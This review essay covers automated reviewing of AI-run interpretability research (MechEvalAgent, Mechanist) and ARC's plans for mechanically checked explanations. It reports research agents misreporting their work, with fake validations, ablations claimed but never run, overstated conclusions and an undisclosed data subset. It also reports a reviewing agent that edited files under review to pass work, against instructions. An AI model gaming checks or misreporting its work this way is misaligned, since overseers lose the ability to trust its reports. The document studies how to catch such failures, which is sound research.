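Tan's group built a reviewing agent, MechEvalAgent, which runs on Claude Code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) require every project to include a plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and a report. The plan lets a reviewer notice when a researcher has quietly replaced the intended method with one that gave better results. In an earlier post, *MechEvalAgent*, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) also ask that the record include dead ends, which show whether an agent revises its hypotheses in response to evidence.

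Several specialised agents then work through a checklist of pass-or-fail items.

| Dimension | What the reviewing agents do | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | compare the plan, code, results and conclusions | the conclusions match the recorded results |
| Reproducibility | run the code, then repeat the experiment in a fresh session | the new results are within 5% of the originals |
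| Generalizability | try the finding on a new model and new data | the finding holds in at least one example |

The agent that repeats the experiment is given the plan and the code but not the report, so it cannot copy the conclusions. However, the plan includes the hypothesis, which reveals the result the researcher hoped for. The generalizability test is lenient, since the agent may try up to three alternative models or datasets and needs only one success.

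Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. In ten, a research agent repeated published work, including the studies of IOI and Greater-Than. In another ten, it investigated open-ended questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories that human researchers had published with their papers.

Three of the paper's authors served as the human experts, and each project had only one human reviewer. The experts used the same checklist, ran the code themselves and took 2.2 hours per project on average. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's.

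### Agreement with the human experts

MechEvalAgent reviewed every project three times, and an item passed only if it passed all three times.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | above 80% |
| Agreement without running the code | about 45% |
| Failures found by the experts that MechEvalAgent also found | 67 of 87 |
| Further failures that only MechEvalAgent found | 51 |
| Projects with at least one reproducibility failure | over 90% |
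| Projects with at least one coherence failure | 80% |

Agreement above 80% is weak evidence that MechEvalAgent can find failures, because most checklist items pass. The checklist has about 22 items, giving roughly 620 verdicts across the 30 projects. If the experts' 87 failures are failed items, an agent that passed everything would have agreed with the experts about 86% of the time. The overlap in failures is more informative. MechEvalAgent found 77% of the failures the experts found, and the experts found 57% of the failures MechEvalAgent found.

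The 45% agreement comes from two restricted versions of the agent, one that read only the report and one that read the code but could not run it. Both marked too many items as failing, so their low agreement was due more to false alarms than to missed problems.

The main evidence that the 51 further failures are real is the experts' own ratings. They scored MechEvalAgent's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5, but they had helped to develop the system. Some of the disagreements are also about wording. MechEvalAgent, unlike the experts, counted repeated blocks of code as redundant, so they agreed on that item in only 30% to 40% of projects. The experts also found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In one project, the agent under review had reported a neuron's effect as +0.13 across a whole task, when the figure came from a single translation exercise.

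Many of the failures counted in the reproducibility figure were missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, which the research agents often fixed a few steps later. The figure therefore doesn't mean that over 90% of the main findings failed to replicate. The scoring is also strict. Suppose each of ten reproducibility items wrongly fails in 5% of reviews. A flawless project would then fail at least one item 40% of the time if the three reviews always made the same mistakes, and 79% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated.

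### A validation that tested nothing and an unreported subset

Tan describes an agent that was working on an IOI-style task and wrote code to "validate" its circuit. The code only checked that each component was on the list of source nodes, and ran no experiment on the network. Any selection from that list, even a random one, would have passed.

Repeating this validation would not expose the problem, because the code runs without errors and gives the same answer every time. To spot it, the reviewer has to know what a validation should establish. Bai, Holtzman and Tan think research agents often lack this knowledge, even though they use words such as "ablation" and "causality" fluently. In some reports, agents described ablation studies that did not appear in their code.

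In one of the IOI projects, the research agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. But its circuit had recovered −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. The circuit human researchers had traced by hand recovered 87%. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes repeat conclusions memorised from published work, which would explain how this agent could reach the standard conclusion from a failed experiment.

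In the second failure, a research agent working on the acronym task reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit. When MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment, it found a similar circuit but a correlation of 0.72, a difference of about 9%. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, but the report did not mention this limit. MechEvalAgent had followed the written instructions and used the full dataset. It flagged the discrepancy in all three reviews, but the human expert missed it.

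The difference between 0.66 and 0.72 would not have been a good reason for suspicion by itself. If each example contributes one point, a correlation of 0.66 from 20 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.85, which easily includes 0.72. The 5% tolerance ignores sampling error, so it would also flag many honest experiments on small samples. It was useful here because it led to the line of code that selected the examples. The circuit scored higher on the full dataset, so the subset had not made it look better.

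### Mechanist and its verification agent

Mechanist, released in August 2026, makes review part of the research process. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, divide the work among four agents, which have separate contexts and communicate through files:

1. The hypothesis agent proposes claims and outlines tests, drawing on a database of about 13,000 interpretability papers and blog posts.
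2. The experiment agent designs and runs the experiments.
3. The verification agent looks for leaked data, invalid metrics and results that do not trace back to a completed run. It then tests whether the conclusions hold with a different method, dataset or model.
4. The iteration agent decides whether to send the work back to the hypothesis agent or the experiment agent.

The cycle continues until the conclusions hold up or the revision budget runs out. The iteration agent also receives an independent review from OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

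The paper presents four case studies:

| Case study | Main result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model on safe laboratory advice written by an unsafe model | 48.6% unsafe answers to new questions | 18.3% when a normal model wrote the advice |
| Finding heads that handle beliefs in Pythia-1B | removing head 4.1 lowers accuracy on other people's beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34 | little change when random heads are removed |
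| Amplifying such heads | accuracy rises by 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B | 3.1 points from a hint in the prompt |
| Steering Evo2, a model that generates DNA | 56.6% of the encoded protein is predicted to form helices | 43.8% without steering, 43.2% with a random feature |

The belief study shows that a reviewer can still have much to question after the experiments have worked. In one of its prompts, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model is asked either where the final is or where James thinks it is. Removing heads 9.1, 7.5 and 12.1 lowered accuracy on questions about reality from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on questions about belief to 1.00. Wang, Fang and colleagues conclude that these heads help the model answer from its own knowledge when someone else's belief conflicts with it.

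A simpler explanation is that the heads may suppress whatever the prompt has just stated, much as the IOI circuit's negative name movers suppress names. Without them, the model would answer "Los Angeles" to both questions, which is correct for James's belief but not for reality. Removing random heads doesn't distinguish between these interpretations. A better test would use prompts that mention Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone.

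Wang, Fang and colleagues do not list any claims that the separate verification agent rejected or changed, or compare Mechanist with a version that lacks this agent, so it is unclear how much the agent contributed. The closest thing to a recorded rejection comes from fixed criteria for localizing a task to a set of heads. Removing the heads had to lower accuracy on the target task by at least 30 points, and by clearly more than removing random heads did, while lowering accuracy on the other tasks by no more than 10 points. The paper reports "no clean localization" in Pythia-410M. Yet amplifying heads brought the largest gain in that model, 15.3 points, so it is unclear which heads the system amplified and whether the gain supports the proposed mechanism.

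The laboratory study's main text says the unsafe model was a version of Qwen3.5-9B, but its appendix says Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A coherence check should catch this discrepancy. It may be a slip in the write-up, but it matters because the standard experiment starts both models from the same base.

In a separate evaluation, Mechanist, Claude Code and an older system called AI Scientist each designed experiments to test claims from 16 interpretability papers. Three human experts scored Mechanist's work about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's, depending on the criterion. Two language-model judges also put Mechanist first, by smaller margins. But Mechanist's verification agent may not explain its higher scores, because Mechanist also has a library of 32 interpretability methods, and the paper attributes its advantage in the examples to knowledge of methods. In one example, Mechanist used the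 technique that the experiment required, while Claude Code substituted another.

### Separate roles on a shared model

A second reviewer is most useful when it notices different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share q of the mistakes, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two reviewers each miss 40% of mistakes, both miss 16% when their misses are uncorrelated, 28% when the correlation is 0.5, and 40% when they always miss the same ones. Having a model review its own work in a fresh session removes the conversation that led to that work, but it does not change what the model learned in training, so the model may still miss the same mistakes.

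Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI review on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are correct. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original session and 28.6% in a fresh one, which was not a significant difference. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

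The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so this result doesn't show that using a different model helps in itself. GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work. Song also found that the errors identified overlapped by 52.2% between sessions of the same model and by 37% to 46% between different models, so changing the model made the reviews somewhat more independent.

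The information a reviewer sees may also affect its review. In an earlier pilot by Song, a verifier and a director could read the conclusions of previous stages, and they only confirmed them. Song does not rely on the pilot, and no other researcher has reviewed it. It is still relevant to Mechanist, whose later agents read the proposal and results that earlier agents leave in the shared files.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying agents' claims, cites a study of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Unrelated errors on a question with three wrong options would match a third of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same family.

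Whether the reviewer uses the same model as the researcher matters less when the check is a measurement. Any model that correctly ran the acronym experiment on the full dataset should have obtained a correlation near 0.72. It matters more when the reviewer has to judge whether an experiment supports a conclusion, as with the heads in the belief study, though a shared model can still give useful criticism. MechEvalAgent repeats experiments with the same model that the researcher used, and it still reported that checking names against a list is not a validation.

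A more direct test would measure whether models are especially lenient towards their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) does this for questions about medical images. Each model judges wrong answers from itself and every other model, with no indication of which model wrote them. The analysis adjusts for how lenient each judge is overall and how convincing each model's errors are, to isolate any extra leniency towards the judge's own errors. Researchers could run the same test with false explanations of a circuit whose correct explanation they know.

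### Evaluating the evaluator

Tan acknowledged in the talk that "we also do not know how to evaluate a MechEvalAgent". Bai and colleagues found that, as a reviewer, Claude Code was reluctant to give negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to pass doubtful work. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, against its instructions. The team restricted its access to files and monitored changes through version control. Requiring three passes also counteracts leniency, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

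Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Only one expert reviewed each project, so the study does not show how often two experts would agree. If two experts would agree on about 80% of items, MechEvalAgent matches an expert's verdicts about as often as a second expert would, but if they would agree on 95%, it matches them much less often. The acronym project also shows that an expert can miss a real problem.

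*Pramana* describes the general difficulty of measuring a judge's accuracy as a regress. The measurement requires correct answers, but the available tests miss some errors. A better standard requires a better judge, and measuring that judge's accuracy raises the same problem.

Planting errors avoids part of this regress, because the person who plants them knows the answers. Bai and colleagues could take sound projects and, in some copies, restrict a metric to 20 examples without saying so or replace an ablation with a check against a list. They could then measure how many of these errors MechEvalAgent finds in the altered copies and how often it raises false alarms on the unaltered ones. A high score would apply only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Wrong interpretations, such as a misleading label for a head that does affect the answer, are harder to plant realistically,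 and networks with known circuits would be the natural place to try.

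## Explanation as a search problem with a mechanical check

A program that scored explanations by a fixed definition would avoid part of this regress. Researchers would still have to agree on the definition, but the program would apply it the same way no matter who or what proposed the explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to develop such a check. Its plan is the strongest case so far for separating proposing explanations from testing them.

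### Christiano's argument

The reasoning in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* comes down to four claims:

1. Researchers can define formally what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour.
2. Given that definition, a program can check any proposed explanation and score it.
3. Finding an explanation is then a search problem whose objective a computer can calculate, so methods such as gradient descent become available.
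4. The search costs no more than finding and running the model itself, so it can go on alongside training.

The claim about search follows from the definition and the check, but the claim about cost needs its own argument.

ARC wants explanations specific enough to distinguish two reasons a model might predict that a smiling face will appear on camera: a person will be there, or someone will tamper with the camera. Most circuit research aims for explanations that people can understand, but ARC doesn't require this. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

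Christiano's simplest argument about how long the search would take compares the size of the explanation with the size of the model. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. If an explanation of one of its behaviours needs no more numbers than that, finding the explanation by exhaustive search would take no longer than finding the model the same way. If training instead improves the model in small steps, the argument holds only if each step requires a similarly small change to the explanation.

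He then gives a counterexample from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. About 200 bits are enough to state the rules, but a regularity in the grid might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. The explanation can therefore be larger than the system it explains.

The claim about how much computation the search takes may still hold, as Christiano shows with gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders can create a strong correlation between cells only if they often form by chance, so a search through random cells will find one about as quickly as the simulation produces one. Any pattern too rare to find this way would also be too rare to explain much. Suppose a pattern forms in one of every million random patches, and the simulation contains 100 million patches. The pattern will appear about 100 times, while a search will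 usually need to examine only a million or so patches to find it.

The example covers structures that arise by chance, but training selects for structures over many steps, so ARC wants the search to run in parallel with training. Christiano calls the bound on difficulty only "plausible", meaning that he has not yet found a clear counterexample. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), he puts the chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it at "less than 50-50".

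Causal scrubbing already scores formal hypotheses mechanically, but some false hypotheses score well. The check has to be reliable as well as mechanical, and the most reliable check is a mathematical proof.

### Turning an interpretation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They studied one network and concluded that its head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Measurements on all 151 networks were consistent with this account.

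They then used the interpretation to prove lower bounds on each network's accuracy. Each proof consists of a theorem that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture, and a record of that calculation for one network's weights. They scored proofs on length, measured in arithmetic operations, and on tightness, which is the proven accuracy divided by the true accuracy. Wherever the interpretation leaves something out, the calculation assumes the values that would lower accuracy the most. This amounts to an ablation that uses the worst possible replacement instead of zeros, averages or values from another prompt.

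A simplified example shows how an interpretation shortens a proof. In the trained networks, a number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the number one below it. Suppose this ratio is exact, copying raises a number's logit by 20 times its share of the attention, and everything else in the network can change the difference between two logits by at most 4. Then the network must answer correctly if copying gives the largest number's logit a lead of more than 4.

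| Sequence | Attention on 50 | Lead of 50 over its nearest rival | Proven correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 48, 48, 48 | 80% | 11.9 | yes |
| 50, 49, 49, 48 | 60% | 5.0 | yes |
| 50, 49, 49, 49 | 53% | 1.4 | no |

A very short proof checks only whether a sequence contains a number exactly one below its maximum. If it does not, the hardest case is a sequence like 50, 48, 48, 48. The lead depends only on the gaps between the numbers, so a single calculation covers 15,752,962 of the 16,777,216 possible sequences. The hardest of the remaining sequences fails, so the proof treats them all as wrong and guarantees an accuracy of 93.9%. A slightly longer proof also counts how many numbers are one below the maximum. It treats only the 252 sequences like 50, 49, 49, 49 as wrong, so it guarantees more than 99.99%.

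The real proofs show the same trade-off, with much larger losses:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing; it runs every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | the network's separate paths | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | the whole interpretation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic step | the whole interpretation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

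The cubic proof shows that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. For the sequence 50, 12, 7, 31, for example, it checks sequences with the same maximum and last number but at most one other value, such as 50, 12, 12, 31.

The last two rows use the same interpretation and take about the same time, but the proven accuracy differs by a factor of two. The algebraic step gives a better estimate of the worst case when two quantities depend on the same variable. A loose bound can therefore come from a clumsy proof or a poor explanation, and a tight bound doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since brute force gives the tightest bound without explaining anything.

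Some evidence suggests that the scores track the quality of the explanation. Several of the short proofs treat the head's attention as a single pattern that depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of equal length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was closer to this pattern. In the clearest case, how closely attention matched the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

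*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations that researchers have obtained by any other method. A proof's validity does not depend on where the idea came from, and a program can verify the calculation. But someone must first write the proof, which can take a lot of work. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for a network with one head. A reviewer given only the sentence "it attends to larger numbers and copies them" would have had to do that work before checking anything.

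### Heuristic explanations

The main obstacle to short proofs with useful guarantees is error in the parts of the model that nobody understands. The head's attention comes from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the product is very accurate. When Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices separately, each error was also small. But they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. In the simplified example, if the worst case rose from 4 to 20, the proof could not certify any sequence, even if the actual errors stayed tiny.

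ARC supported this work but considers proofs unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes the problem to the difficulty of proving that structure is absent. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives a good estimate that one in ten is 0, but proving this is extremely hard. ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, in which the best guess assumes no structure and changes only when someone points some out. A heuristic explanation of the same maximum-finding network gave an estimate much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs did.

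ARC scores a heuristic explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, which outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. If "true" and "false" seemed equally likely, each output would take one bit to encode. But the last gate is an OR gate, which gives "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so each output takes only log₂(4/3), about 0.415 bits. Encoding the observation about the OR gate takes one bit.

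| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also match up in a regular way | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half computes the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation is the right one, because a statement or its negation is always true. The table also shows that a computable score does not make a search easy. Noticing the NOT gates is essential but improves the total by only 0.08 bits. If describing that pattern had taken one more bit, a search that accepted only improvements would have rejected it and might have stopped at 107.25 bits. Agents made a similar mistake when they undid correct repairs to damaged networks because the first repair brought no visible gain.

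A heuristic explanation is also a weaker check than a proof, because newly discovered structure can overturn the explanation but not a valid proof. ARC hopes to reach robust conclusions by searching thoroughly enough for structure. Confidence in an explanation then depends on how good the search was, so proposing an explanation and checking it are no longer independent.

### An estimator that trusts its explanation

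In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete standard, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. A program reads the network and an explanation of it, and estimates the network's average output. The explanation is good enough if this estimate is at least as accurate as the average from random test runs that take the same time. If the outputs have variance V and there is time for N runs, the requirement is

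average squared error ≤ V / N

The program may run the network on some inputs, but it may not assume that other inputs behave the same way. If it tries 100 inputs and the output is 1 each time, it may count only those 100. Because an explanation could just state the average, the program has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC wants to use such estimates for rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an AI system fails this way only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one failure. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

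One version of the principle turns Christiano's claim about the computation needed to find explanations into a precise conjecture. The conjecture is that for any training procedure, there is a program that monitors training and produces a good explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time.

However, this version does not require the explanation to be checkable. Suppose training generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the strangest average output. A program that observed training could report this, but there might be no efficient way to confirm it from the finished network. ARC therefore has the estimator use the explanation without verifying it, with a guarantee that the whole procedure is accurate on average across training runs. Requiring checkable explanations would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, a factor of a billion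 for a network with a billion weights. The post expresses doubt that this is feasible.

Christiano's original argument for separation depended on the check on each explanation. Researchers can still compare the final estimates with test runs, but only for events common enough to show up in them. For the rare failures that ARC cares about most, they would have to rely on the guarantee.

### Many explanations that pass

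Even a perfectly reliable check might accept several incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The team first searched all the possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. It then interpreted each circuit by searching for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate whose value always matched the neuron's activity. It found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

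They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for each inside the network. One algorithm checks that at least one of the inputs A and B is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether only A or only B is true.

| A | B | A or B | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
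| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. After its first step, the "at least one, not both" algorithm no longer distinguishes A alone from B alone, while the other still does. The team found both algorithms in the same network, in 159 places altogether, each with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

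Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The numbers fell when the team trained a network to compute up to four gates at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

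These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from some added noise, so an interpretation of a neuron has few chances to fail, while a circuit for indirect object identification has to work for thousands of combinations of names. The circuit search also ran each circuit in isolation, without testing whether the intact network used it. But the perfect interchange scores came from interventions on the intact network, so stricter causal tests did not remove the ambiguity.

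Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this did not narrow the candidates to one. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer an algorithm for estimating whether two interpretations are equivalent, which could at least show how many of the candidate explanations really differ.

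The team also responds that uniqueness may not matter. If the purpose of an explanation is to predict or control a network, any explanation that does so is good enough. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the physical world in different terms, and physicists use both because their predictions are identical.

This is a good answer when the surviving explanations agree about every case of interest. It is less reassuring in Christiano's camera example, where "a person is there" and "someone has tampered with the camera" could both account for the model's predictions during training. The difference matters because the two explanations lead to different expectations later. To tell them apart, a check has to include a case where they disagree, and someone has to think of the tampering explanation to know which case to include.

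### Circuits that are hard to find or hard to check

ARC's conjecture about the computation required concerns explanations that may be as large as the network. Circuit researchers usually want small explanations. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies how the time needed to find these grows with the size of the network. It analyses MLPs and treats each neuron as a unit.

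A problem is tractable if that time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Σ₂-complete problems are believed to be harder still, because even checking an answer is hard.

| Task | Finding an answer | Checking a given answer |
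|---|---|---|
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | tractable | easy |
| A circuit of any size that gives the network's answer on one input, plus one neuron it cannot do without | tractable | easy |
| A circuit of at most k neurons that gives the network's answer on one input | NP-complete | easy |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the answer on one input | NP-complete | easy |
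| At most k neurons that carry over the answer from another input when patched | NP-complete | easy |
| A circuit of at most k neurons that matches the network on every input | Σ₂-complete | hard |

In the NP-complete rows, a small circuit for one input may be very hard to find, but anyone can check it by running it once. Christiano's argument depends on this asymmetry, which disappears when the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. A network with 30 on-off inputs has over a billion input combinations, and a single mismatch would refute the claim that the circuit matches. Researchers therefore test circuits on samples of prompts, so a circuit that passes can still fail on other prompts.

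Redundancy can be hard to check even for one input. Suppose someone claims that a network's answer would survive the removal of any k neurons from a certain set. A single combination whose removal changes the answer disproves the claim, but confirming it requires ruling out every such combination. For the same reason, testing a sample of subsets could never have proved the indirect object circuit complete. The problem is coNP-complete, so correct claims apparently have no short proof. The check is manageable for small sets, since ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets, but a hundred have about 10³⁰.

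Adolfi and colleagues also showed that finding small circuits remains hard in shallow networks, and that no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size unless standard assumptions in computer science are wrong. They found that counting the circuits that pass is hard too, so listing them all, as Méloux and colleagues did, is not feasible for large networks.

### Worst cases and trained networks

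These results rule out an efficient method that works on every network, but the networks people train may not be among the hard ones. Fitting a neural network to data is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent does it well enough in practice. The NP-complete circuit problems can be translated into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that programs often solve quickly. This translation doesn't work for finding circuits that must match the network on every input.

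Researchers can also settle for a circuit with at least one indispensable part, the tractable task in the second row of the table. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC gives useful results because it is well suited to this task. For the toy network max(A, B) + D, for example, ACDC's circuit {B, D} fails without B. The behaviour must break somewhere between the full network and an empty one, so a program can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range. For the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, this would take about 15 runs instead of 32,000. However, the resulting circuit might contain many unnecessary parts and could still omit backups such as A.

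ARC has a different way around the worst case, which is to watch the network as it trains. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that standard analysis would be hopeless if a network's weights were scrambled like this. Watching training might still work, because the observer would see each structure as it formed. If this is right, an explanation may depend on information that a reviewer with only the finished network does not have.

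The search could also take too much compute if it tries to explain too much, as David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, describes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search rewarded for finding deeper causes might try to rediscover Newton's theory, which could take far more compute than training the model. But a search that accepts too much as brute fact is useless. It can reasonably leave unexplained why "Obama" follows "Barack", but not why a model behaves well in tests.

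In a 2026 reply on the same page, ARC argues instead that the search should explain everything the network computes and take as given only facts about the outside world that the training data reflect, preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model. ARC concedes that this makes the plan more ambitious, since researchers who failed to explain a computation could no longer call it a brute fact.

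ARC has made the most progress on MLPs with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of these networks without running any inputs through them. The method tracks averages, correlations and similar statistics from layer to layer. The paper proves that for small enough errors, under some assumptions about the network, the method's running time scales better than sampling's by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

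Random networks are useful controls for other methods because they have learned no mechanism. For the same reason, the estimator here did not need an explanation of the network. The result supports ARC's default assumption that structure is absent, but does not show whether a program can find structure where it exists.

Trained networks have proved much harder, even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 weights, it says that matching the accuracy of random sampling would be "a major research breakthrough". The later overview by the ARC researcher acknowledges that the organisation does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of using structure to get a better estimate.

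Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months of his August 2026 post.
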